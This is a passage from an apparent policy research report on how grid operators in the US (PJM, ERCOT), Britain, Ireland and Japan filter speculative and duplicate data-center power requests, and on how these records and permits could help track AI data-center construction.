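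The disclosure duty would do more to identify duplicates, because PJM could learn that two utilities were planning for the same customer. But it would apply to whoever requests transmission service, which is often a utility or an electricity supplier. That applicant may not know what else the developer has filed, especially if the developer uses a different company name for each site. The rule would also miss duplicate requests from developers competing for the same tenant, unless PJM treated the tenant as the customer.

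FERC also wants grid operators to publish searchable data on specific large loads and the estimated cost of their grid upgrades before the sites connect, as White & Case notes. An inspectorate could use this data to follow individual projects instead of regional totals. The data's value would depend on whether PJM had to name the customer and record cancellations.

None of this became binding in June. PJM and its utilities had until August 17 to respond, and they could ask FERC to extend the deadline by up to 90 days, to mid-November. FERC would still have to approve or impose new tariff language. FERC also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements and to allow time for agreements that are nearly complete, so new rules may not apply to many of the projects already in the forecast.

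## The Texas disclosure rules and the 2026 audit

In June 2026, FERC asked PJM why it did not require applicants to disclose similar requests for the same customer. Texas had required that disclosure by law a year earlier. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, now also makes developers swear before a notary that their disclosures are complete. In August 2026, the governor ordered an audit to check such statements.

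By September, ERCOT had provisionally admitted 362 projects to its next grid study and left out 373. Outsiders cannot match most of these projects to a site or an owner, because ERCOT keeps information on individual customers confidential.

### From 48 to 474 gigawatts

ERCOT's queue of large loads may have held only about 48 gigawatts in 2023, although that number is hard to trace to an ERCOT document. Recent totals are better documented. In June 2026 the queue stood at 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it for data centers, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). By September it had reached 474 gigawatts, an increase equivalent to 72 sites of 500 megawatts each.

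Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, compares the large-load queue with the grid's record demand of a little over 90 gigawatts. Texas developers completed 22 percent of the power-plant capacity they requested between 2000 and 2019. If developers completed the same share of the large-load queue, those sites would need about 104 gigawatts, more than the record.

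Texas officials expect less new load than the queue implies. Kern reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said on a podcast in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In April, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said that even the demand forecast was higher than the growth he expected.

One outside estimate of planned data centers is also far below the total in the queue. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates that Texas has roughly 3.4 gigawatts of data centers in operation, 4.7 under construction and nearly 29 planned, according to *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, a newsletter from the policy group Life:Powered. The planned capacity equals about 7 percent of what data centers have requested. Property analysts probably miss some sites that developers keep quiet and may measure a site's size differently from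 ERCOT, so the 7 percent isn't a completion rate.

The commission has a separate rule, developed in Project 58480, on which large loads belong in ERCOT's demand forecast. ERCOT wrote the entry tests for its new grid study with that rule in mind, so that the study and the forecast would eventually use matching criteria. A project that failed the tests would then probably also drop out of the forecast.

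### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. The law told the commission to write standards for new or expanded connections where demand at a single site exceeds 75 megawatts, partly to keep other customers from paying for power lines that nobody uses. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026) lists what the standards must include:

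- proof of site control;
- a flat study fee of at least $100,000;
- financial security set in dollars per megawatt, plus payments toward the cost of the connection;
- disclosure of backup generators and of "substantially similar" power requests.

The cut-off leaves out some fairly large AI sites. A company could build three 70-megawatt data centers in different counties without making any of these disclosures, and each could hold tens of thousands of H100 chips.

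In March 2026, the commission published a draft of the detailed rule in Project 58481. It would have required developers to post $50,000 per megawatt before ERCOT studied a project. They would have lost about 80 percent of that deposit if they later shrank or dropped the project, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). After the study, a developer would have had 30 days to sign a final agreement and pay a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, and could have applied its deposit to the fee. For a 500-megawatt site, dropping out would have cost about $20 million and going ahead $25 million, not counting the cost of the connection.

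In September the commission adopted a softer version of the rules that removed the non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to meet the milestones for drawing power, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

The fee was probably less useful than the forfeiture for telling real projects from placeholders, because every developer that signed would have paid it, including those that went on to build. The forfeiture applied only to developers that backed out, though it is unclear how much of it survived. The longer deadlines also make early warning harder, because a stalled project can keep its place for longer before anyone can rule it out.

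### How far the duty to disclose duplicates reaches

ERCOT's *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a revision of its planning rules, requires each developer seeking to enter a project in the new study to tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request in Texas whose approval would lead it to withdraw, delay or materially change this one. A delay counts if it lasts at least a year, and a change counts if it alters the requested power by at least 20 percent or moves the connection point.

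Suppose a company requests 500 megawatts near Dallas and another 500 near Houston but intends to build only one data center. It must tell the Dallas utility about the Houston request, including its location, size, timing and utility, and its serial number if ERCOT has assigned one. If the second request were in Ohio, the company would not have to disclose it, because the rule covers only requests in Texas, including areas outside ERCOT's grid such as El Paso.

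The disclosure duty also depends on the developer's account of its intentions. A company that claims it would build at both sites need not report either as a duplicate, and demand for AI computing is strong enough to make that claim believable. The text does not mention affiliates, so a developer with a separate company for each site might argue that no company has made a second request. The duty would not reveal several developers competing for the same tenant either.

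The developer may disguise competitively sensitive details in its answers to the utility, and the utility may share those answers only with ERCOT and the commission. ERCOT can demand the hidden details but must keep them confidential. ERCOT assigns the serial numbers and receives requests from every utility on its grid, so it is well placed to spot a duplicate that a developer did not disclose.

Developers must also disclose other facts that would help an inspectorate, including their progress on site studies and permits, the quarter in which each phase will start drawing power, and whether the site will generate its own electricity. If they plan backup generators, they must list the number, capacity and fuel as far as they know them. The utility can ask for updates on site studies and permits as often as every quarter. If a project's start date slipped repeatedly, or its developer never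 applied for a permit, the project would begin to look like a placeholder well before the developer withdrew it.

A developer that gives a false answer can lose its place in the study. ERCOT may ask for supporting documents until April 2027 and may check whether a site is ready. If the evidence conflicts with a sworn statement, the developer gets a chance to explain. ERCOT removes the project if it then decides that the statement was false in an important respect, or if the developer doesn't respond in time. The site cannot draw power until a later study covers it. The provision sets no fine, although a false oath might carry penalties under other laws.

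Losing a place in the study could delay a data center by years. This is a serious penalty for a developer with land and a tenant, but a much smaller one for a speculator with no tenant.

### How Batch Zero works

Under the old process, utilities studied each large customer separately and sent the results to ERCOT for approval. As requests piled up, engineers had to redo many studies. ERCOT is now moving to group studies, much as Order 2023 required for power plants. The first group, called Batch Zero, was open only to projects that had already made progress under the old process.

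The commission approved the plan on June 18, 2026. Gleeson said it would ensure that officials "know who is serious about connecting to the Texas grid," according to BIC Magazine's *Texas regulators pass plan to manage massive power use by data centers*. Developers had until July 10 to meet most of the requirements, and utilities had until July 24 to send ERCOT the evidence.

ERCOT sorts projects into three categories. "Base loads" include sites that already have power and planned sites that meet strict conditions. ERCOT includes them in the study as settled demand, without reconsidering whether the grid can serve them. "Studied loads" compete for the remaining capacity. All other projects have to wait for a later batch.

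The table compares the main route to base-load status for a planned site with the requirements for a studied load.

| Requirement | Base load, main route | Studied load |
|---|---|---|
| Grid studies | Complete and still valid | At least one approved study, or completed studies that need redoing |
| Land | Deed, purchase agreement or long lease | The same, or an option to buy or lease |
| Customer | The developer will use the site itself or has a binding contract with the user | None |
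| Construction | Equipment with long delivery times ordered, work on the connection authorized | None |
| Financial security | Estimated cost of grid upgrades, or $50,000 per megawatt if there is no estimate | $50,000 per megawatt |
| Duplicate requests | Disclosed under oath | Disclosed under oath |

The customer test addresses the hardest kind of duplicate, in which several developers request power while competing for the same technology company's data center. At most one of them should be able to show a binding contract for it. The contract must run for at least five years after the site reaches full demand, so a letter expressing interest would not be enough. Texas partly avoids the objection that led FERC to drop a similar test for power plants, because it treats developers without a tenant as studied loads instead of turning them away.

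A developer without a tenant can still reach base-load status if it has all the discretionary local approvals, such as zoning, and binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation builder. These are good signs that a building will go up, but they don't show who will use it or whether it will hold AI chips.

The developer of a studied load has little money at stake. A 500-megawatt site must post $25 million, about 0.5 percent of its construction cost at the Joliet rate. Exelon's signed customers in Illinois and the Mid-Atlantic posted about five times as much per megawatt. A Texas developer can also use a guarantee from a parent company with an investment-grade credit rating instead of cash, so the requirement burdens mainly land brokers and smaller developers, as in Ohio.

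Some base loads owe no security because their studies found that the grid needed no upgrades to serve them. This makes sense for security meant to protect other electricity customers, but it means the security is not a uniform test of how serious a developer is.

Serious developers can also miss the deadlines. Cholla asked ERCOT to move one cut-off for completed studies from March 4 to March 17 to accommodate a project called Venus, but ERCOT kept the original date. A project that missed the cut-off wasn't automatically excluded, but ERCOT had to check whether its studies were still valid given the projects that had qualified earlier.

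Under the original schedule, ERCOT would tell the developer of each admitted project by April 9, 2027, how much power the site could have in each of the following years. The developer would then have 30 days to sign an agreement or leave the batch. ERCOT would rerun the study for those that signed, and Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) gives fall 2027 as the expected date for a final transmission plan. The number of signed agreements will be a much better guide to future data centers than the number of projects admitted, but it won't be available until almost a year after developers filed their sworn statements.

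Developers can get more power than the grid can reliably deliver if they agree to reduce their use when ERCOT tells them to. They can also pair a data center with its own power plant and cap what it takes from the grid, in which case ERCOT records both the cap and the site's full demand. This gives Texas a better measure of such sites than an ordinary power request, which may show only the power drawn from the grid.

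### 362 projects admitted and 373 left out

Weber (2026) reports the preliminary result from September in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. The numbers may change because some disputes over eligibility were still open.

| Status | Projects | Requested power | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to Batch Zero | 362 | 191.8 GW | about 530 MW |
| Left out | 373 | more than 300 GW | more than 800 MW |

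About half of the projects were admitted, but they account for at most 39 percent of the requested power. That share is close to the 43 percent that remained in Ohio after AEP Ohio asked for site control and a study fee. The projects left out were larger on average, which fits the record for power plants.

The two groups total more than 490 gigawatts, exceeding the 474 gigawatts in the queue. The lists may cover different dates. Batch Zero also includes some sites that already have power and would no longer be in a queue of unserved requests.

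The 373 projects were not all placeholders. Many may have filed too late to have the required studies, which is little indication of whether they had land or money. ERCOT received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules, and 21 came from developers that lacked a qualifying study, according to Mondaq. ERCOT refused to consider those 21. A company that asks for an exception is probably more serious than most, though some land brokers might ask too.

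Not all 362 admitted projects will go ahead. A project can qualify as a studied load without a tenant, and its developer needs only an option on the land. If every admitted megawatt carried the standard deposit, developers would have posted about $9.6 billion. The real total is uncertain because some base loads owe a different amount or nothing.

Vistra, a company that owns power plants in Texas, reportedly expects 12 to 15 gigawatts to connect by 2030. That is 6 to 8 percent of the admitted total, but the two numbers measure different things:

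- The admitted total gives the full demand that projects have requested, while Vistra's estimate is for 2030, when many sites will still be adding computers.
- Studied loads cannot start before January 2028, and ERCOT will allocate power to them over six years, so some could open after 2030 without having failed.
- Batch Zero includes industrial sites and sites that already have power, as well as planned data centers.
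- ERCOT may offer a project less power than it requested.

So the comparison suggests that an inspectorate would find few of the admitted projects running in 2030, though it doesn't show that more than 90 percent of them will fail. At the average size of an admitted project, 12 to 15 gigawatts would be about 23 to 28 sites. Sending inspectors to all 362 would be wasteful, but officials could check every project from their desks. At 40 hours per project, that would take about eight people working for a year.

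ERCOT has a shorter list of projects close to opening, drawn from its quarterly test of how sites due to connect soon would affect grid stability. To start drawing power between January and March, a site must qualify for the test by the previous August 1, five to eight months ahead. In August 2026, ERCOT identified six projects for the first quarter of 2027 and 17 that might qualify for the second, according to Mondaq. The list gives about as much warning as the Commerce Department's proposed six-month notice, and it should contain few placeholders because the projects need completed studies and financial commitments. However, it covers only sites large enough for ERCOT's process and doesn't show what computers they will hold.

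### The audit of August 2026

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers trying to connect to the grid before allowing any more to proceed. Opposition to data centers had been growing across the state, with residents worried about pollution, water and grid reliability, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

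ERCOT had planned to check developers' statements during the Batch Zero study, but the governor's order required it to check them first. As a result, ERCOT missed its August 7 deadline for sorting projects into categories (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). Officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

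Mondaq describes two separate checks. One applies to all developers seeking a place in Batch Zero for a project of 75 megawatts or more, including factories. In this check, ERCOT asks for the documents behind each sworn statement, such as the lease, the proof of security or the customer contract. Developers that don't answer, or whose statements prove materially false, lose their place.

The other check is a survey of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 megawatts or more that don't yet have power. It has more than 250 questions, on topics including water use, cooling, tax breaks, noise and on-site generation. Its lower cut-off makes it more useful for finding AI data centers than Senate Bill 6 alone, since 25 megawatts can power well over 10,000 H100s and their cooling.

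The survey also asks who owns and controls each project, not just which affiliate filed the request. ERCOT could use the owners' names to group projects that a developer filed under different companies and check whether the developer had disclosed them as duplicates.

Regulators told state lawmakers on August 19 that they lacked explicit authority over many of these subjects and would rely on developers to answer voluntarily, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). The law firm has set up a trade association for Texas data centers, so it has an interest in the outcome. A developer would not lose its place in Batch Zero for ignoring the survey, but ERCOT would note the missing answer in its report.

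ERCOT had responses from 93 percent of 465 projects by November 5, Scripps News reports, and from 95 percent by early December. Developers had good reasons to cooperate even without a clear legal duty, because ERCOT had paused new connections, many of the same companies also needed to pass the check of their sworn statements, and Gleeson had warned that the results would shape new laws.

The high response rate is probably weak evidence about the projects that ERCOT left out of Batch Zero. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) describes the survey as covering large customers eligible for Batch Zero and medium-sized ones. ERCOT had identified 157 medium-sized projects in April. Adding them to about 300 large data centers gives roughly the 461 projects that ERCOT planned to survey in September. If that is how ERCOT chose them,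 the survey missed most of the 373 excluded projects, the group most likely to include placeholders, and is a poor measure of the speculative share of the whole queue.

The pause also exempted data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, sites outside ERCOT's grid, and sites that generate all their own power, according to Houston Public Media. Companies could therefore avoid the delay by staying off ERCOT's grid. Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider options that did not need ERCOT's approval. Kern mentions a Chevron power plant for Microsoft that will operate without the grid. If stricter rules push more developers off the grid, the Texas queue will contain fewer false alarms but omit more real projects.

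### Confidential answers

ERCOT promised to keep each developer's answers confidential and publish only combined results. It later asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to release the projects' energy and water use, noise levels and locations. By December 3, the developers of only six projects had shown they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*.

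Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, told the commission that developers may have been reluctant to reveal exact locations. In response, ERCOT asked for the county instead of GPS coordinates, but it refused to let companies choose which of their other answers to publish. In January 2027, ERCOT plans to release the answers of companies that agree to publication. Regulators will not name the projects that decline.

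Even if many more developers agree, the public version will be less useful for early notice. A project's county and electricity use may be enough to match it with news reports or land records, but not to find an undisclosed project on a satellite image. ERCOT did not ask to publish ownership. The developers most willing to appear in a public database have also probably announced their plans already.

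Although 95 percent answered, only six projects agreed to publish, which is relevant to an early-notice rule. Texas companies gave the state detailed information on the condition that competitors and neighbors would not see it. A national agency might get similar cooperation if it could make the same promise. Passing the records to an international body would be harder, since developers would have to trust every government with access to them.

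As of December 3, ERCOT had not published the audit's findings. It planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present the results to the commission on December 17. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own pause on data centers after she takes office in January. Her pause may therefore delay some projects that pass the audit, and such a delay would not show that their developers had given up.

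## Power requests in Britain, Ireland and Japan

Like Texas, Great Britain has a single grid operator that can compare requests from many utilities. The publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) manages connections to the transmission network of England, Scotland and Wales. Placeholder requests still entered the British queue, where demand tripled within seven months and reached almost three times the country's peak consumption. Irish and Japanese officials have also had to tighten their rules for connecting data centers, but they chose different remedies.

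### The British queue

Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator, reports that contracted demand in the queue rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025. Peak demand in 2025 was 45 gigawatts. Nearly all the growth was on the transmission network, where the total rose from 17 to 97 gigawatts, while on the local distribution networks it rose from 24 to 29.

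These totals cover contracted connections, so they should be firmer than American totals that include inquiries. Ofgem still believes a significant share of the projects will never connect.

Roughly 315 data centers account for about 73 gigawatts of the queue. The 206 largest, of 100 megawatts or more, make up 93 percent of that. Ofgem estimates that building all 315 would cost £693 billion, or about 23 percent of the UK's annual output. By comparison, Bloomberg put the worldwide AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 at about $650 billion.

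Ofgem blames land speculators and companies that keep spare requests, much as critics in the United States do. A speculator may need to sell only one or a few sites to make a good return on its whole portfolio. Ofgem describes these portfolios but doesn't count the requests in them.

Requests can also change purpose after they enter the queue. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers converted at least 9 gigawatts of battery projects on the transmission network into data centers. Several companies told Ofgem that financial incentives favored switching, partly because of earlier connection reforms. An inspectorate that read only new requests would have missed these data centers.

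Sources differ on how many projects are financially committed. Computer Weekly reports that Ofgem counted 140 data centers seeking 50 gigawatts in February 2026, of which 71, seeking about 20 gigawatts, were financially committed. NESO's *Demand Call for Input*, which summarizes a voluntary survey of the whole demand queue, reports that a significant majority of projects declared a financial commitment with evidence, although most had not yet secured planning permission. Developers with weak projects had little reason to answer, which may partly explain the higher share.

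### A fee that developers lose if they leave

Ofgem proposes a "commitment fee" for data centers of 40 megawatts or more, including those already in the queue. A developer would put up between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer, and get the money back at energization. It would forfeit the money if it abandoned the project, and would also pay if it reduced the capacity.

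The range equals 2.5 to 7.5 percent of average construction cost. A 100-megawatt site would have to secure £23.8 million to £71.3 million. Even the lower rate is about six times the $50,000 per megawatt that Texas requires, at recent exchange rates. Ofgem also looked at Spain, which asks for €40,000 per megawatt, and understands that this has had limited effect on the data center queue there.

A fee of this size would make land speculation less attractive. Suppose a developer has a one-in-ten chance of selling or building a site and would otherwise forfeit the fee. Ignoring interest, the developer would have to earn nine times the fee on a successful site to break even on average, or about £2.1 million per megawatt at the lower rate. That is more than a fifth of the cost of building the data center.

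A large technology company that accepted offers for five 500-megawatt sites and built only one would forfeit between £475 million and £1.4 billion on the other four, enough for even a company of that size to notice. Most of the American deposits described earlier are too small to have much effect on such a company.

Serious developers would also bear a cost, mainly while they waited for a grid connection. Ofgem modeled a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center with an annual return of 14.7 percent. The lower fee reduced the return to 14.5 percent if the site connected in 2029, and the higher fee reduced it to 13 percent if the site connected in 2035. Ofgem concluded that fees in its range would not materially affect viable projects. But in the same model, the higher fee cut the present value of the 2035 project by about a third, from £127 million to £84 million. Ofgem assumed that the developer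 would deposit cash, the most expensive option, so the real loss could be smaller.

A place in the queue already involves a financial commitment, because developers generally have to post security for the full cost of their grid connection when they accept an offer or soon after. In a sample of 19 data centers, Ofgem found that the median security was 7.9 percent, apparently of construction cost, which is above the top of the proposed fee range. As of July, Ofgem had not yet decided on a separate rule change that would cut the initial security to about 0.2 percent. With that change, some developers could post less in total under the new system than they do now.

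The existing security protects consumers from the costs that network companies incur for a connection, so a developer that leaves before much work has begun presumably loses little. By leaving then, it would still forfeit the entire commitment fee.

Ofgem also considered a fee that would rise as the project advanced. Of the 120 respondents to its earlier call for input, 36 supported that design and 18 supported the fixed fee that Ofgem chose. Ofgem scored its options on four objectives, and the fixed fee scored highest, with 16 points out of 20. Its lead came entirely from being simple to administer, because on the other three objectives the fixed fee, the rising fee and a third option that returned the money in stages each scored a combined 11 points.

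An inspectorate would probably prefer the rising fee, which would push out doubtful projects much as the rising penalties in Order 2023 do. Ofgem gave the rising fee the top score for encouraging withdrawals. Under the fixed fee, a developer that has posted the money may keep its request open in the hope of finding a buyer.

### Milestones and the missing end user

Britain already had some checks on readiness, which a consultant described to a working group at METI, Japan's economy ministry, in March 2026. To get a firm offer on the transmission network, a developer must show that its project is ready, for example by securing land, and that it fits national energy policy. The developer can then lose its contract if it misses deadlines for steps such as permits and the start of construction.

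Ofgem wants to add milestones specific to data centers. Developers would have to show that they have a credible user for the computers, have ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and have the financial and technical ability to finish. Separate requirements would apply to companies that will run their own sites and to those that plan to lease or sell them. A developer that failed to meet its milestones could lose its place in the queue.

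Requiring proof of a user, as the Texas rules do for projects that want guaranteed capacity, would help most with duplicates from competing developers. If three developers named the same technology company, NESO could ask how many sites that company wanted. This would work only if the proof had to identify the company, and the proof would come later than the fee.

The government also wants to publish a list of strategically important projects, including those in AI growth zones (areas it has selected for AI data centers), and move them to the front of the queue. The list would give early notice of some large AI sites without anyone having to search the queue. In December 2025, ministers and Ofgem gained streamlined powers to change connection rules, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026), a law firm's briefing. They can use these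 powers until December 2028.

The fee and the new milestones were still proposals when Ofgem published its figures, so neither had removed any requests from the 73 gigawatts. Ofgem took comments until September 16, 2026, and planned to decide later in the year. It credits earlier reforms with bringing forward about 7.8 gigawatts of projects by an average of six years, but that figure doesn't show how many placeholders left the queue.

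### Ireland's generation requirement

Ireland restricted grid access before Britain did. In November 2021, its regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU had rejected a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry wrote in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the restrictions amounted to one in practice.

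The CRU replaced that policy on December 12, 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three criteria for data centers that draw more than 10 megavolt-amperes, which is about 10 megawatts:

- whether the developer can provide new generation, on site or nearby, that it can turn on when needed;
- whether it provides new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of the data center's annual demand;
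- where the data center will connect, since some areas are short of power.

A new data centre's on-site or nearby power plant must also be able to supply the wider market, according to *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (The Irish Times, 2025).

These rules are meant to protect the electricity supply, but they should also discourage placeholder requests. A data center with a steady demand of 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If wind farms produced 30 percent of their maximum output on average, supplying 80 percent of that would take about 270 megawatts of new turbines. A land broker without backers would struggle to produce a believable plan for that much generation.

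The rules also create more evidence for an inspectorate to check. A developer has to arrange a power plant near the data center as well as renewable projects, and each should produce its own permits and contracts. The 10-megawatt cut-off also helps, because a site of that size can hold several thousand H100 chips and would not be covered by the Texas law. But a serious company that could not arrange the generation might build in another country.

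Ireland's restrictions after 2021 limited connection offers but did not necessarily reduce requests. In central Ohio, developers kept requesting power throughout a moratorium on new agreements. To learn whether Ireland's policy reduced demand or moved it elsewhere, researchers would have to compare applications before and after November 2021 and trace what the unsuccessful applicants built. A fall in Irish applications could mean that developers made fewer speculative requests, or that they built real data centers in London or Frankfurt instead.

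### Reserved but unused capacity in Japan

Japanese officials use the word *karaosae* for reserving grid capacity without using it. Unlike the typical American placeholder request, such a reservation may be for a data center that is already open.

METI's *局地的な大規模需要に対する規律確保について* (2026), a paper on discipline for large electricity users, explains how reserved capacity can go unused. A developer might contract for 100 megawatts in 2028, 200 in 2030 and 300 in 2032. The regional network company plans for 300 megawatts from the start to avoid rebuilding the connection twice. If the developer takes only 50 megawatts in 2028 but says it still wants 300 in 2032, the network company must keep the full 300 available, and nobody else can use the remainder.

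METI cites a customer that was due to reach its full contracted amount in 2023. The customer had not done so by October 2025 and postponed the date again, while the network company continued to hold the capacity.

METI surveyed data center developers seeking high-voltage connections in the Tokyo, Kansai and Kyushu regions to find out how common such changes were. METI's *局地的な大規模需要に対する規律確保について* (2025) presents the results and the network companies' records for all 264 projects. Developers had changed the size or timing of 144 of them.

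| Date of reaching full demand | Size raised | Size unchanged | Size cut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved earlier | 2 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Unchanged | 6 | 19 | 0 | 25 |
| Moved later | 41 | 51 | 12 | 104 |
| Total | 49 | 78 | 17 | 144 |

The 19 projects in the middle of the table had changed only an intermediate stage of their contracts.

Delay was by far the most common change, and some developers postponed reaching full demand by more than ten years. Developers raised the final size almost three times as often as they cut it. This doesn't fit the idea that they routinely ask for too much and scale back later, although a developer can raise its request and still never use the power. The records leave out projects that had already withdrawn, so they can't show what share of all projects were completed.

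One estimate of unused capacity is for Inzai, a city near Tokyo with Japan's leading cluster of data centers. The consultancy Shulman Advisory reports that the Tokyo utility TEPCO had confirmed by early 2025 that about 30 percent of the capacity data centers first applied for would go unused. Even so, METI found that requests in the area exceeded what the planned grid works could supply.

METI's survey also shows how little a power request can reveal about who will control the computers. Of the 165 developers that answered a question about ownership, 47 planned to sell the facility, two had already sold it, and 41 were undecided. Most of the others planned to rent out space. Only one intended to own the site and install servers for its own use.

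The answers about land are rare evidence of how a strict filter could delay serious projects. Of the 88 developers that had all the land they needed, 58 had obtained it by the time the network company accepted their application. The other 30, about a third, got it later. A rule requiring land at the time of application would have turned those 30 away or made them wait. Some would probably have bought land sooner under such a rule, and some may never build, so a third is a rough upper estimate of the share of serious projects that the filter would delay.

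### Taking unused capacity back

METI's first proposal, in September 2025, was that developers would lose their application if they did not pay their share of construction costs within three months of the network company agreeing to supply them. In a sample of 56 completed payments, only about 40 percent had arrived within three months. Some of the others were not really overdue, because network companies timed their payment requests according to the date when supply would start.

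In April 2026, METI proposed to cancel applications if the developer left out necessary information or changed the project enough to affect the engineering study. Developers could still make minor changes. The rule would stop them from reserving a place with a site plan they expected to replace.

The other proposals deal with data centers that grow too slowly. In areas with many applicants, if a developer was more than one year late in reaching any stage of its contract, the network company could give the missing capacity to somebody else. If the developer in METI's example still took only 50 megawatts in 2029 instead of 100, it would lose the other 50 from all later stages, and its final amount would fall from 300 to 250. A developer that failed to reach its final amount for a longer period, which METI had yet to set, would also have to pay the costs the network company had incurred.

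This mechanism would give an inspectorate regular corrections to the size of a real project, which few American queues provide. However, the corrections would come after the site was due to open, so they would do little to remove false alarms beforehand.

Officials had not settled which customers the rules would cover. At a June 2026 meeting, members of METI's working group supported a size threshold that would cover about 10 percent of cases, according to the official summary, *次世代電力系統ワーキンググループ（第１１回）議事要旨* (2026). They discussed hoarding among customers of 30 megawatts or more. One member warned that developers could split a project into smaller requests to avoid the rules. AEP Ohio's tariff prevents such splitting only at a single location.

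### Whether one operator can find duplicates

A national operator can compare requests more easily than dozens of utilities can if the same facts have been recorded about each one. NESO had not done this. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, it said it would have to check contracts and other records by hand to find out which demand projects were data centers, and would still not know which were likely to proceed.

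Even the basic totals differ. NESO's *Transmission connected demand* (2026), another information reply, gives about 20 gigawatts in the queue, while Ofgem reported 97 gigawatts on the transmission network the previous June. Reform is unlikely to have removed the difference. Even if the distribution queue consisted entirely of data centers, Ofgem's 73 gigawatts would still include at least 44 gigawatts at the transmission level. NESO warned that its total could change substantially once it finished categorizing projects.

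Central control made it easier for British officials to collect information about projects in the transmission queue. On March 13, 2026, NESO sent a mandatory information request to demand projects in that queue. Distribution companies also collected data, although their customers could decline to answer. Ofgem then compared the results with records at Companies House, Britain's public company register, and by July it could describe the main types of developer and their costs. In the United States, a similar exercise would require the cooperation of many utilities, even within PJM.

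METI had to send its survey through Japan's regional network companies. Some of the questionnaires then went through electricity retailers, which often stand between the network company and the developer. At the March 2026 meeting, working group member Sakamoto said that readiness checks would be effective only if combined with disclosure of duplicate requests or rules on capacity reductions. A company with three well-prepared sites would pass a readiness test at each, even if it intended to build only one.

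Another possible remedy is to limit the number of requests per company. TEPCO Power Grid's *特別高圧・高圧 発電量調整供給契約申込に関する手続きについて* (2026), a guide for power suppliers, includes such a limit on connection studies for grid batteries, but not for data centers. A similar limit for data centers would need to count affiliated companies together, and it could hurt a large cloud company that really wanted many sites.

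### Requests in two countries

A national grid operator cannot tell from its own queue whether a company has also requested power in another country. Suppose a cloud company wants one 500-megawatt data center in Europe and requests power near London, Dublin and Frankfurt through three local subsidiaries. Each request could come with land, money and detailed plans, and the three files might not show that the company intended to build at only one of the sites.

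One place to compare such requests might be ENTSO-E, an association of 40 transmission operators in 36 countries (ENTSO-E, *Data centres and the power system*, 2026). Its members would need permission to share confidential applications and a common way to identify each subsidiary's ultimate owner. Every country would need its own version of Ofgem's check against the British company register, and a search limited to Europe would miss an alternative site in Texas or Japan.

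Texas asks developers whether approval of one request would lead them to drop another. This question is useful because a common owner behind three requests would not prove that they were duplicates. An international agreement could require companies to answer it for requests in every member country. Inspectors could then compare the answers with later withdrawals and question a company that repeatedly abandoned one site soon after another won approval.

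A fee can discourage these duplicates without any exchange of information. At Ofgem's proposed rates, abandoning a 500-megawatt British request would cost between £119 million and £356 million, no matter where the company built instead. The company would therefore have good reason to decide where to build before accepting the British offer. But it could drop its British request first and keep its cheaper requests in other countries, which would reduce false alarms in the British queue but not elsewhere.

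## Permits and satellite images as checks on power requests

A company that requests power near London, Dublin and Frankfurt for a single data center will clear land at only one of the three sites. It must also acquire land, apply for permits and order equipment before it builds. Outsiders can observe many of these steps without the utility's records and use them to check which requests have become projects.

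The most reliable signs also come late. At one of the world's largest AI data centers, in Abilene, Texas, ground work began about 16 months before the first AI building was fully running.

### What outsiders can see

Land purchases are among the earliest signs of a planned data center, but they are weak evidence because land brokers also buy land. The buyer's name may reveal little about who is behind the purchase. Cleanview gives the example of Wildcat LLC, a holding company for Meta, in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*.

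A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. The application may include blueprints, the number of buildings, the address and the owner's name. If the developer plans its own power plant, the permit often lists turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out, as Cleanview found when it traced on-site power projects. Equipment orders are private, so these lists are often the closest public substitute, although the developer may not have ordered the turbines yet.

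Satellite images can then show cleared land, walls and roofs, a substation, and finally cooling equipment. By this stage the developer is spending far more than a study fee. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years.

### How Epoch AI tracks construction

The best-documented public effort to combine this evidence is by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In late November 2026, it covered 96 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including 15.1 gigawatts for the computers themselves.

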